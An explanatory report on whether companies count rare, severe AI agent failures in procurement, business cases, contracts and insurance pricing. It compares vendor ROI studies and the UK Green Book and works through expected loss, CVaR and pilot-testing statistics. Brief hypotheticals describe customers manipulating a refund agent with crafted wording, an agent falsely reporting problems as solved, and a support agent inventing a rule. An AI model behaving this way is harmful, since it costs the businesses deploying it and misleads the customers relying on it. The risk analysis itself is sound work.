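# Whether companies count severe AI failures when they buy and deploy AI

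## How companies decide on AI, and where the cost of failure can enter

Companies buy artificial intelligence (AI) much as they buy other business software. Someone proposes a use, a finance team weighs the benefits against the costs, staff try the product, lawyers negotiate a contract, and a manager switches the system on. The vendor is the company that sells the AI model or product, and the deployer is the company that uses it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, in which nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The survey also covered AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling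 up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

Mistakes cost more with agents than with chatbots, because an agent with access to the payment system can move money itself, while a person has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before money moves. It is hard to tell how much weight companies that deploy AI give to the chance of a rare and very large loss, partly because few of them publish their reasoning and partly because people use "AI failure" for events that have little in common.

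### Three kinds of failure

An online retailer, for example, might want an AI agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. Such products are on the market. *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes a voice agent that looks up a caller's order and processes a refund. Suppose the retailer's agent saves $2 million a year in staff time and costs $800,000, made up of $560,000 in fees and $240,000 in refunds paid by mistake. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that customers find wording that makes the agent pay them refunds they aren't owed. In that case, word spreads online, and over a holiday weekend the agent pays out 100,000 refunds of $200 each, $20 million in all.

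If the retailer abandons the agent after six months because it never worked well, that is a project failure, and the company loses roughly what it spent. Most published failure rates measure project failures. Gartner (2026), a research firm, put the failure rate of AI projects in IT infrastructure and operations at 20% and blamed ambition and poor scoping. Fierce Network's *Infrastructure AI stalls before ROI, research finds* reports that only 28% of the same projects fully met expectations. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. These figures help show how often AI budgets are wasted, but they don't measure severe failures like the one in the holiday weekend example.

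The $240,000 of mistaken refunds is an example of routine error, meaning the frequent, cheap mistakes a system makes in service. CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI* reports that 51% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey had seen at least one negative consequence from AI. The most common was inaccuracy, which 30% had seen.

The holiday weekend is an example of a severe failure, a rare event in which a deployed AI system causes a loss far larger than the project's yearly benefit. The mistake behind the loss may look ordinary. The support agent of Cursor, a maker of coding software, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, the kind of error that staff correct every day. But the story spread among developers and, according to CMSWire, subscribers cancelled.

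Project failures and routine errors show up in ordinary accounts without anyone looking for them. A cancelled project leaves an overspent budget and a sponsor who has to explain it. Mistaken refunds come to about $20,000 every month, so the finance team can track the amount, compare it with what human clerks used to cost and include next year's figure in the plan. A severe failure with a 1% yearly chance leaves no entry in 99 years out of 100. Accounting rules add to this problem because, under both international and US standards, a company generally sets money aside for an uncertain loss of this kind only once the loss has become probable.

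Most firms have no record of their own AI failures to learn from. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, roughly 8% reported an AI-related incident. That figure does not distinguish minor incidents from severe ones, so the share that has had a severe failure is presumably smaller.

### Expected loss, tail risk and CVaR

Risk managers have ways of describing a loss that has not happened yet, and three of them recur in any discussion of AI risk.

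Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. For the retailer, a 1% annual chance of losing $20 million adds $200,000 a year to the $240,000 of routine errors, for a total expected loss of $440,000.

Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from rare outcomes with very large losses. The retailer's tail risk is the $200,000 of its $440,000 that comes from one year in a hundred.

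Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of cases, which for CVaR95 is the worst 5%. Leaving routine errors aside, the retailer loses $20 million in one of its five worst years in a hundred and nothing in the other four, so its CVaR95 is $4 million.

The choice of measure matters because one gives $200,000 and the other $4 million for the same agent. A large retailer might dismiss the first figure, but its finance chief might worry a great deal about the second. Finding a source for the 1% is a harder problem, and everything else in the calculation depends on it.

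### One purchase, from idea to renewal

A refund agent usually goes through eight stages between the initial idea and its second year in service. Job titles vary by firm, and small firms combine several stages, but firms tend to divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Who usually decides | What the company judges that person on |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Chief executive or head of a business unit | Growth, cost targets, visible progress on AI |
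| Business case | Finance chief or investment committee | Return on the money spent |
| Pilot | Head of customer service, with IT | Complaints resolved, speed, customer satisfaction |
| Vendor check | Procurement and information security | Price, timetable, a complete file |
| Contract | Company lawyers and procurement | Signing on acceptable terms |
| Risk sign-off | Risk or compliance officer, or an AI committee | Compliance with policy, few incidents |
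| Launch | Head of customer service | Launch date, cost per complaint |
| Renewal | Whoever holds the budget | Savings against plan |

Most of these people earn credit when the agent goes live and saves money. The risk officer is the clearest exception, but it is unclear how much say risk officers have. According to Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), which draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders, the chief executive has the final word on major AI investments at 40% of organisations and the head of IT at 23%. Nearly half the organisations had a chief AI officer, but only 4% gave that officer the final word. The main influences on these decisions were technology chiefs, finance chiefs, AI committees and other senior leaders. Risk officers may well sit on those committees, but Verdantix does not list them separately.

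The idea stage fixes more of a company's exposure than it appears to. Forrester's *Your AI Strategy Already Made a Risk Decision. Have You?* argues that leaders under pressure to show results drift towards customer-facing uses that are hard to reverse, and rarely notice that they have made a risk decision. This is one analyst's impression from conversations with marketing leaders, but the reasoning applies to the retailer. Once it chooses an agent that pays refunds instead of one that drafts them for a clerk, it is exposed to most of the possible $20 million loss. Haste makes matters worse. Gartner's Tech Buying Behavior Study (2026) found that purchases outside the regular planning cycle, often made at the urging of a board or chief executive, were 1.5 times as likely to produce serious conflict in the buying team. Teams in such conflict were seven times as likely to regret the purchase.

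The next step is the business case, the document that sets a project's expected benefits against its costs to win approval. Its main measure is return on investment (ROI), which is net benefit divided by cost over a stated period. The retailer's ROI is $1.2 million over $800,000, or 150%. Managers who focus on that ratio can miss even fairly visible losses. Fortune (2025) reported that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" when the company reorganised its customer service around AI, and that quality had suffered. Customers notice poor service within weeks, but a manager who tracks cost per complaint has much less reason to include in the business case a loss that may never happen.

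Pilots are good at finding routine errors but poor at finding rarer ones. Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, reports that buyers want to see a product work on their own messy data before they commit, and a few weeks of real complaints will show the retailer roughly how often the agent refunds the wrong person. Ammanath and Rowan (2026), of the consultancy Deloitte, point out in *The hidden ROI of AI* that a pilot can succeed with a small team, clean data and an isolated environment, and that models that perform flawlessly in testing often mishandle unusual inputs at scale. A three-month pilot has about a 1-in-400 chance of meeting an event with a 1% yearly probability. The chance is lower if the pilot covers only some of the customers, because fraudsters have little reason to target a trial.

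A buyer could ask about failures at other customers during due diligence, the checks it makes on a vendor and its product before signing. Buyers do seem to be asking for more proof. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* describes buying as more rigorous, with less tolerance for unproven claims. But much of the proof comes from the seller, and asking for too much may deter bidders. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the factsheets that vendors write about their own AI for public agencies, researchers asked agency staff whether requiring factsheets had ever deterred a vendor.

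The contract then determines who pays. The two most important terms are the liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other, and the indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified kinds of claims. If the vendor's cap were one year's fees, the retailer could recover at most $560,000 of its $20 million loss.

Risk sign-off should be the stage at which someone asks about severe failures, but the question may reach senior executives only if spending is high enough. At one fast-growing online retailer, according to The AI Summit New York's *Who is really buying AI*, engineering teams buy their own AI tools, and top executives step in only when spending crosses a threshold, by which time the decision is often made. This account comes from an event organiser and describes a single firm, so it is not evidence of how common the practice is. Spending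 is a poor trigger because the possible loss depends on what the tool can reach, and a cheap agent may have the same access to the payment system as an expensive one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a better check, in which outside assessors ask leaders which benefits and risks they considered in deciding to go ahead, what alternatives without AI they looked at, and how they documented the process.

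Someone sets the agent's permissions at launch, and vendors give fairly specific advice on this. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* tells developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and lists "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Amazon's newer refund agent, which hands over to a person only when a refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment. OpenAI's suggestion that developers add new safeguards as they encounter failures is less helpful. That works well for mistakes that happen every week, but the retailer would add its safeguard only after a weekend that cost $20 million.

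Renewal comes a year later. A year without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even a tool with a 10% annual chance of disaster would get through its first year without one nine times in ten. Roughly 70% of the 123 senior operators in Yen's survey did not measure AI's impact at all, and internal champions largely determined whether a tool survived its first renewal. (Yen invests in enterprise AI companies and was writing for founders who sell to such buyers.) In Gartner's study, the person accountable for the goals changed in 42% of the purchases with serious conflict, so whoever accepted the risk may also have moved on. Companies also face pressure to loosen the controls. Amazon's new evaluation tools help companies spot agents that pass too many cases to humans, according to Wheatley, and the refund limit works by making the agent pass cases to humans.

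### Five ways to price in a loss

A possible loss is priced in when it changes the decision. It can do so in five ways, and they enter at different stages.

1. A number in the business case. If the finance team adds the $200,000 of expected loss to the retailer's costs, ROI falls from 150% to 100%.
2. A paid-for safeguard. The retailer hires people to approve larger refunds or to watch the agent's activity at weekends, and gives up part of the saving to do it.
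3. A contract term. The vendor accepts a higher liability cap or an indemnity, perhaps for a higher fee.
4. An insurance premium. An insurer agrees to bear part of the loss in return for a yearly payment.
5. A refusal or a limit. The retailer drops the project, or narrows what the agent may do.

A company can limit an agent and still keep much of its speed. *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원* (최, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, describes an Amazon feature that lets an agent start a refund but runs the eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment in an order that the company sets and the agent cannot change. For a retailer, this would prevent most of the losses an agent could cause over a bad weekend, provided that managers read what they approve.

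The test is whether the company would have decided differently about the purchase, its terms or the agent's permissions if a severe failure had been impossible. An estimated cost of failure passes even if the project is still approved, because the same estimate would have led the company to reject a project with smaller benefits. An entry in a risk register fails if it changes no price, clause or permission. Failing the test is not in itself a criticism of the company, since going ahead unchanged can be reasonable, for instance where the worst loss is small relative to the firm.

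Surveys provide only loose evidence on whether companies count severe AI failures. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to McKinsey's trust survey named security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, which suggests that worry about losses holds deployments back. But "security and risk" covers everything from a leaked email address to a loss large enough to ruin a quarter's results, and the same survey found that companies were acting on fewer risks than they considered relevant. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents who credited AI with the largest gains were much more likely than others to be working to mitigate unauthorised or unintended actions by AI. The answers do not show whether that work cost them anything or changed what they deployed.

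A company can also appear to pass the test by accident. Suppose the retailer lets its clerks refund up to $200 without a manager's approval and applies the same rule to the agent. Nobody had a severe failure in mind, and the rule would not prevent one, because each of the 100,000 refunds is exactly $200, which is within the limit. A cap on the agent's total refunds per day would stop the run within hours, but a retailer has little reason to set one unless someone there has already considered that the agent could keep issuing refunds all weekend.

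## What AI business cases count and what they omit

A finance team assessing an AI agent can start from a template. Consultants publish worked examples, vendors offer online calculators, and governments issue rules for their own departments. Anyone can add a row to a template, but filling in the existing rows is easier than arguing for a new one. If no row covers severe failures, the investment committee will see the retailer's 1% chance of losing $20 million in a weekend only if someone thinks to include it.

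### How Forrester arrives at a 396% return

The research firm Forrester sells technology vendors a method called Total Economic Impact (TEI). Gliedman (2003), in *The Foundation of Sound Technology Investment*, traces it to the research company Giga in 1997, which later became part of Forrester. Gliedman writes that IT departments tended to judge projects by low cost or technical elegance, and that TEI added what the business would get in return. TEI covers costs, benefits, flexibility (the value of being able to do more later) and risk, which Gliedman equates with uncertainty about the other three.

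In a typical study, a vendor pays Forrester to interview some of the vendor's customers. Forrester merges them into an imaginary "composite organization", estimates three years of costs and benefits for it, and then makes the estimates more cautious to allow for risk. The vendor gets sales material, and the buyer gets something close to a ready-made business case. Forrester advertises a rise in conversion rate from 1% to 2.5% on the page that markets the method to vendors.

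Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of Agentforce For Customer Service* (2025) covers a purchase much like the retailer's. Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, commissioned the study, and Agentforce is its platform for building AI agents. The composite company has 50 customer service staff and receives 500,000 cases in the first year. Its agent answers questions, changes orders and issues refunds. Over three years Forrester puts the benefits at $2.8 million and the costs at $564,000, for an ROI of 396%. (Both are present values, meaning that Forrester marks down later years by 10% a year.)

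Only a few line items produce that result. In the first year, the agent resolves 125,000 cases by itself, saving eight minutes of staff time on each. At $23 an hour, that is worth $383,333. It also saves staff six minutes on each of the other 375,000 cases by collecting information beforehand and writing the summary afterwards, which is worth $862,500. The costs counted are Salesforce's usage fees and the staff time needed to set up, learn and manage the agent.

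| Line | Estimate | Risk adjustment | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved, year 1 | $1,245,833 | −15% | $1,058,958 |
| Usage fees, year 1 | $150,000 | +10% | $165,000 |
| Setup and training, before launch | $35,214 | +15% | $40,496 |
| Managing the agent, year 1 | $32,750 | +15% | $37,663 |

Years two and three repeat the same lines with more cases. The agent issues refunds, but Forrester has no line for mistaken ones, so the study omits routine errors as well as severe failures. In the retailer's case, routine errors alone cost $240,000 a year, more than the composite company pays for its agent.

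### Does the risk adjustment cover anything worse than a disappointing return?

Without the adjustment, the ROI would be about 549%. By lowering benefits and raising costs, the adjustment takes roughly $550,000 off the project's value over three years, or about $220,000 a year. This is slightly more than the $200,000 a year that the retailer can expect to lose to the holiday-weekend failure. Someone defending the method could therefore say that Forrester has made a general allowance of about the right size, and that it doesn't much matter what the allowance is called.

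I don't think this defence works, because the size is a coincidence.

 

Forrester takes the percentage off the savings, so the deduction depends on how much staff time an agent saves, not on what the agent can access. An agent that pays refunds gets the same 15% deduction as one that only drafts them if both save the same number of hours.

Forrester lowers the savings because companies differ in the number and complexity of their cases, in staff training, in handling times and in pay. It raises the usage fees because the number of credits per case and Salesforce's pricing may change, and the setup costs because buyers differ in technical skill, data quality and the complexity of the agents they build. The allowance is meant to cover projects that save less or cost more than planned for these reasons. If it also had to pay for a runaway agent, nothing would be left for those shortfalls.

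Forrester defines risks as the uncertainty of the benefit and cost estimates, so its risk adjustment doesn't cover a loss that nobody estimated. Gliedman's older account could cover such a loss, at least in principle. Gliedman imagines 50 organisations that buy the same technology with the same projections, and treats the spread of their actual results as the risk. If each had the retailer's 1% yearly chance of disaster, there would be a 78% chance of at least one disaster among them within three years, and it would account for most of the spread. But Gliedman's list of risk factors covers large projects, products that don't deliver the promised functions, vendors that need replacing, scarce skills, untrained users, reorganisations and shifting markets. It also includes "legal or legislative risk", but this means a change in the rules that forces a change of plan, not a lawsuit over something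 the system did.

Even if an analyst wanted to include such a loss, Forrester's method would greatly overstate it. Forrester bases its risk factors on the triangular distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity by its lowest, most likely and highest values. The average is the sum of the three divided by three. This suits a fee that will probably match the estimate but might come in 5% below it or 35% above it, and it gives an average of 10% above. For the retailer's severe failure, the lowest and most likely values are both zero and the highest is $20 million, so the average is $6.7 million a year, about 33 times the true expected loss. The distribution also implies a one-in-four chance of losing more than $10 million in a year. An analyst using this method can either leave out the rare loss or include a figure so inflated that it outweighs everything else in the business case.

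The interviews are also unlikely to reveal a severe loss. Forrester spoke to six decision-makers for the Agentforce study, and Salesforce supplied the customers' names. Even if Salesforce had picked them at random, and each company had a 1% yearly risk of a severe failure, there would be only about a 6% chance that any of them had one in a given year. A vendor also has little reason to suggest a customer that has had one. Several of the six had joined Salesforce's test programmes for Agentforce and received discounted help with setting it up.

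If the composite company faced the same risk as the retailer, including the missing line would add $200,000 a year of expected loss and cut its ROI from 396% to about 164%. Most investment committees would presumably still approve the agent, but a committee choosing between several projects might rank it differently and be more interested in a daily limit on refunds.

### Safety on the benefit side

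Forrester's studies mention security mostly as a reason to buy. The Agentforce study lists "security and trust" as an unquantified benefit, and in it the chief technology officer of a healthcare company praises Salesforce's built-in filtering and access checks. The study covers greater autonomy in its section on flexibility. Forrester notes that the interviewees' agents worked within predefined workflows and scripted rules, which made them a lower-risk place to start, and presents the later move to agents that carry out more complex actions as a source of extra value. That move would also raise the possible loss, but the flexibility section is about opportunities and has no entry for the added loss.

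*The Total Economic Impact™ Of Microsoft's Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), which Microsoft commissioned from Forrester, draws on interviews with eight people at six organisations and a survey of 420 users of Microsoft's tools. It models a company with 10,000 employees and $2.5 billion in revenue, and estimates benefits of $44.5 million against costs of $20.2 million, an ROI of 120%.

This study includes some safeguards in its costs. The composite company employs three people full time, at $405,600 a year, to run its agent programme, and their duties include governance and data security as well as the data platform, tools and training content. Some of its spending on outside consultants also goes on governance and security. The costs therefore arguably reflect a small part of the risk, although the figures don't show how much of this work concerns severe failures. None of the three cost categories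 (planning and management, agent development, and subscriptions and usage) has a line for losses, and the risk adjustments of 10% to 15% again cover such things as in-house skills, the number of agents and Microsoft's pricing.

Several interviewees worried about harm from AI that their employees might use without permission. An applications architect at a healthcare technology company expected staff to use agents whatever the company did, which would create data protection problems, and saw an approved Microsoft tool as the remedy. That argument is sensible, but it makes the danger of AI a reason to buy more of it, while the business case omits the danger of the approved agents.

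### A vendor's calculator

Vendors also offer free calculators that need no interviews. Salesforce's calculator for an AI customer service agent has four inputs: the number of service staff, their average pay, the cases each handles per day, and the share of cases that the buyer wants the AI agent to take over by the third year. It calculates the benefit by multiplying the number of staff by their average pay and by that share. The cost is about $0.30 for each case the AI agent handles.

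Suppose a service desk has 50 people, each earning $50,000 a year and handling 40 cases a day for 260 days, and the target is for an AI agent to handle 50% of the cases. In the third year, the agent handles 260,000 cases at a cost of $78,000. The benefit is $1.25 million, so the net gain is about $1.17 million. The calculation has no input for mistakes of any size. If 1% of the agent's cases ended in a mistaken $50 refund, the refunds would total $130,000, well above the agent's fee.

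Salesforce's calculator for a loan agent has a similar gap, even though losses are lenders' main worry. It assumes a 5% improvement in the approval rate, multiplies the additional loans by the lender's average margin, and subtracts $0.50 per application. Bad loans count only if the user enters a margin that already allows for defaults. Even then, the past average may overstate the profit on the new loans if they go to applicants the lender would previously have turned down.

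Salesforce tells users of the calculator that the results are illustrative and should not be relied on, and that licences and implementation cost extra. But a manager can also download the results as a document and pass it on. For a service agent, this *ROI Report* has rows for productivity benefits, investment in Agentforce, net benefit and estimated credits. It has no row for incidents, liability or insurance, and no hint that one might be missing.

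### The UK Treasury's Green Book

Public bodies work from a fuller template. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is the UK finance ministry's guidance on weighing the costs, benefits and risks of public spending. Central government departments must follow it for significant proposals. A department that wants an AI agent to answer claimants would use it, though it is not specific to AI.

The Treasury tells officials to include the cost of risks and divides that cost into three parts: impact, correction and prevention. For the retailer, these would be the $20 million in refunds, the work of stopping the agent and trying to recover the money, and whatever the retailer had spent beforehand on limiting the agent or monitoring it overnight. The Treasury's examples of risk include fraud and litigation. Officials should also include contingent liabilities, which are costs that arise only if some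 event occurs, in the expected cost of risk. The Treasury's approach therefore covers incidents and liability, but not insurance, because the government insures itself. Officials also calculate a contingency, a sum to cover the remaining risks, which the department uses to judge what reserves it needs.

The Green Book is also wider than a company's business case because officials have to count costs to households and businesses as well as to their own department. If an AI agent wrongly refused thousands of claims, that would therefore count as a cost even if nobody sued. If the agent overpaid claimants, however, the money might count only in the separate financial case. The Treasury treats payments made with nothing given in return as transfers, which the financial case always includes but officials may leave out of the cost-benefit analysis because one side gains what the other loses.

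Officials must also correct for optimism bias, planners' tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. Without better evidence, they use standard percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. For equipment and software development, they start by adding 200% to the capital cost and reduce this towards 10% as they deal with the causes of overruns. For outsourced services, the range is 0% to 41% of operating costs. The percentages come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of large public projects. The study had too little data to recommend a figure for benefits that fall short, or for operating costs outside outsourcing.

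These allowances are large for a department that builds its own computer system but small for one that rents an AI agent. Forrester's composite company spends $35,214 before launch, so a 200% uplift would add about $70,000. Officials who classed the agent as outsourcing would add 41% to its running costs, or about $75,000 in the first year. Either sum might cover a difficult installation. Like Forrester's 15%, neither would depend on whether the agent could pay out money.

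The Treasury's Green Book has a short passage on tail risks, which are rare but very large losses. It asks officials to consider these risks "proportionately" and warns that common ways of expressing uncertainty often miss them. One example is the P90 value, the level that costs do not exceed in 90% of cases. The retailer's P90 for the holiday-weekend loss is zero, because the loss occurs in only one year out of 100. "Proportionately" leaves a lot to officials' judgment, though the Treasury does say that effort should match a proposal's risk and complexity as well as its cost.

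*Examples of appraisal calculations* (HM Treasury, 2026) describes an imaginary infrastructure project that costs £100 million and carries an optimism bias allowance of £66 million. Officials spend £10 million to remove a risk that would have added £30 million to the building cost, so the project's cost rises to £110 million and the allowance falls to £36 million. The risk affects the appraisal, but it is a construction overrun, the kind of risk that such allowances have always covered.

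The same document, however, leaves the possible cost of a lawsuit out of its figures. One option for reducing pollution is to regulate businesses, at a public cost of £10 million. According to the summary table, that cost may rise by another £10 million if businesses successfully sue the government, but the table gives the range around the £10 million as plus or minus zero. Officials in the example reject the option, but for its other drawbacks. The Treasury offers these cases only as illustrations, and a real department might do better. Still, a reader who copied the layout would record a severe loss only in the notes column, which is roughly what a private company would do in its risk register.

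For someone in the retailer's position, the most useful item in the Green Book is probably the switching value, the value of an assumption at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. The Treasury expects officials to calculate switching values for the option they prefer. By this method, the composite company in the Agentforce study could bear an average loss of about $900,000 a year before the agent's value fell to zero. A $20 million failure would cause that average loss if its yearly probability were 4.5%. A finance chief may feel able to say whether the true probability is below 4.5% without knowing whether it is 1% or 0.1%.

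| Template | Line for incidents | Line for liability | Line for insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, Agentforce study | None | None | None |
| Forrester, Microsoft study | None for losses; some spending on governance and security | None | None |
| Salesforce, calculator | None | None | None |
| HM Treasury, Green Book | Yes, as impact, correction and prevention costs | Yes, as legal risk and contingent liabilities | None, because government self-insures |

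### What companies say they measure

Templates are indirect evidence of what companies count, because a careful company could add a line for losses to Forrester's model. The Agentforce study briefly describes one business case that a company actually wrote. An executive at a technology firm with 115 employees told Forrester that the firm had presented the agent internally as a way to avoid hiring. This account is one sentence from one customer of the vendor that paid for the study, and the business case may also have covered risk.

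Surveys cover many more companies, but their questions are about returns. Futurum Group (2026), a technology research firm, surveyed 830 IT decision-makers worldwide on how they judge AI. Direct financial impact, meaning revenue growth and profitability, made up 21.7% of primary answers, nearly double its earlier share, while productivity gains fell by 5.8 percentage points. This shift could lead companies to give severe failures more weight or less. A company that judges AI by profit will notice a $20 million loss in the quarter it happens, but until then, spending to prevent one makes its AI look less profitable.

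Surveys were already asking companies about benefits by 2003. Gliedman's paper on TEI that year drew on a survey that asked Giga's clients what percentage of their major projects had "business plans with estimates of benefits". Almost 60% of the companies required or developed a business case for more than three-quarters of their major projects. Few later checked whether they had received the benefits. Neither question covered losses, and none of these surveys examined the business cases themselves, so they can't show how many account for a severe failure.

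Published failure rates for AI projects are even less relevant to severe failures. The most quoted is a 2025 figure from MIT's NANDA project, that 95% of AI pilots brought no measurable return. A pilot can be in the 95% because it didn't work, because it saved time that never turned into money, or because nobody tracked its results. The last may be common, since most of the operators in Yen's survey did not measure AI's impact at all. All three can happen without a severe AI failure. The figure is a good reason to reduce the expected benefits, as Forrester does, and perhaps by much more than 15%.

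The project failure rate gives no information about severe failures, and it may mislead people who use it as a general measure of AI risk. The projects that can do the most damage are mainly the ones that succeeded, because companies connect them to real customers and payment systems and keep them running for years. The rise in abandoned projects that S&P Global recorded is misleading for the same reason. When more companies abandon AI projects before production, the project failure rate rises but exposure to severe failure falls, since a refund agent that a retailer scraps before launch can't pay out any money.

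## How a rare, severe failure can be given a price

A finance team that includes severe failures in its business case has to estimate the size of the loss and its yearly probability. The size is usually much easier to estimate, because a company knows how many payments or bookings its AI agent can access and roughly what each is worth. But a small change in the probability can decide whether the project goes ahead.

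### From $1.2 million to $40,000

The probability of a severe failure depends heavily on how many cases an agent handles, and the retailer's figures leave that out, so this section uses a second invented example. A travel company uses an AI agent to change and cancel bookings. The agent handles 200,000 cases a year, brings a benefit of $2.0 million and costs $0.8 million to run, including $0.4 million in vendor fees. The business case therefore shows a net gain of $1.2 million. Unlike the retailer's, this running cost excludes the cost of mistakes.

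The agent gets 0.5% of cases wrong, and each mistake costs $200 to fix. The 1,000 mistakes a year cost $200,000, which leaves a gain of $1.0 million.

Now suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one group's trip, and the agent cancels every booking that carries the same tour operator's code. The company has to rebook 40,000 travellers at an average of $750 each, which costs $30 million. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected loss is $300,000 and the gain falls from $1.0 million to $0.7 million. The agent is worth having until the probability reaches about 3.3%, when the expected loss cancels the whole gain. The Green Book calls this probability the switching value.

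Expected loss is a good enough measure for a company that could absorb a $30 million loss as one bad year among many. A company with $20 million in the bank could not, and an insurer that took on the risk would want payment for the money it had to keep ready. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a premium that adds a charge for the tail:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95

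Here θ (theta) is a margin on top of the expected loss, and λ (lambda) is the charge for each dollar of CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of years. λ can be thought of as the yearly cost of keeping a dollar in reserve. The travel company's CVaR95 is $6 million. With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the premium is $0.36 million plus $0.60 million, or $0.96 million.

| Travel company, invented figures | Charge | Yearly gain left |
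|---|---|---|
| Benefit minus running cost | | $1.20m |
| After routine errors | $0.20m | $1.00m |
| After errors and expected loss at 1% | $0.30m | $0.70m |
| After errors and full premium at 1% | $0.96m | $0.04m |
| After errors and full premium at 2% | $1.92m | −$0.92m |

The premium is very sensitive to the probability. For a single possible loss with a yearly chance below 5%, CVaR95 is 20 times the expected loss, because it averages the same loss over the worst 5 years in 100 instead of all 100. With these settings, the premium is 3.2 times the expected loss, which lowers the break-even probability from 3.3% to just over 1%. A finance chief who believes the chance is 1% would narrowly approve the agent, and one who believes it is 2% would reject it.

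The choice of λ matters just as much. Xu and colleagues test values from 0 to 1, and at 0.3 the travel company's premium would be $2.16 million, more than the agent's entire benefit. Higher values make premiums more likely to cover the insurer's costs. In their simulations, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of one-year portfolios with λ at 0.3 and 79.8% with λ at 1.0. Without the CVaR term, that share stayed in the low single digits, even with a larger θ. But with λ at 1.0, only 51.5% of the simulated deployments were still worth insuring for the buyer. A real insurer could probably manage with a lower λ, because the simulated one had no outside capital or reinsurance.

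A company that keeps the risk itself can choose its own λ. If $30 million is a small part of its yearly profit, a λ near zero is sensible. Two finance chiefs who agree on every estimate can therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about the same agent.

### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose the travel company tries the agent on 1,000 real cases and sees no severe failures. If the chance of a severe failure in each case is p, the chance of 1,000 clean cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n clean trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

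For the pilot, this means a rate below 0.3% per case. At 200,000 cases a year, a 0.3% rate would produce 600 severe failures. Nobody at the company would believe the agent is that dangerous, but their confidence would have to come from something other than the pilot.

A 1% yearly chance of a severe failure, spread over 200,000 cases a year, is one failure in 20 million cases. By the rule of three, the company would need about 60 million cases without a severe failure to show that the rate is no higher than this, which would take its agent 300 years. Showing that the yearly probability is below the 3.3% switching value would still take 18 million cases, or 90 years.

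These figures are optimistic because the rule of three depends on assumptions that a pilot rarely meets. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists them: the cases must be independent and match the mix that the agent will meet in service, the system must not change, and whoever judges the results must recognise any failure.

The travel company would struggle with all of these. If its 1,000 pilot cases come from 100 tour groups, and the cases within a group always succeed or fail together, they carry only as much information as 100 independent cases, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. A pilot in March would not include an airport strike in August. The company may record a case as a success when the agent wrongly reports that it has solved the problem. Vendors also update their models, and Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between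 versions of ChatGPT only months apart, so much of the evidence may be out of date by the time the company has collected it.

Ordinary testing works for more frequent failures. Zhao describes a hypothetical customer-support system that answers billing questions but cannot act on accounts. Its owner accepts a new version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures, such as materially wrong billing advice, is below 2.5% per conversation. About 120 test conversations with no serious failures would be enough. The threshold is illustrative, but at the travel company's volume it would allow up to 5,000 serious failures a year. A company could tolerate that rate for bad advice that staff can correct, but not for a $30 million loss.

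Red teams, testers who try to break a system, don't measure the probability either. They deliberately pick hard and suspicious cases, so the number of faults they find depends largely on where they look. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

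A red team can still help estimate how bad a failure could get, which is the other number in the business case. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers use red teaming for this and tests under normal conditions to estimate how often failures happen. In their outline of a premium, they multiply severity, probability and exposure (how much the customer uses the agent), adjust for the system's design, the industry and accumulation risk, and add a profit margin. For the travel company, a $30 million loss with a one in 20 million chance per case, over 200,000 cases, gives the same $300,000 as before. With no adjustments and a profit margin of 20% of the premium, the total would be $375,000. This is less than the earlier $0.96 million mostly because the outline has no separate charge for CVaR95.

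Trout and colleagues also offer a good reason not to give up on pricing such failures. By the 1970s, insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents accurately despite very little data, because they inspected plants and employed their own engineers. Experts who understand how a system can fail don't need 60 million trials to estimate its risk. But a nuclear plant changes slowly over decades, while a travel company's vendor may replace the model behind the company's agent within a year.

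### Estimating failure rates from fewer tests

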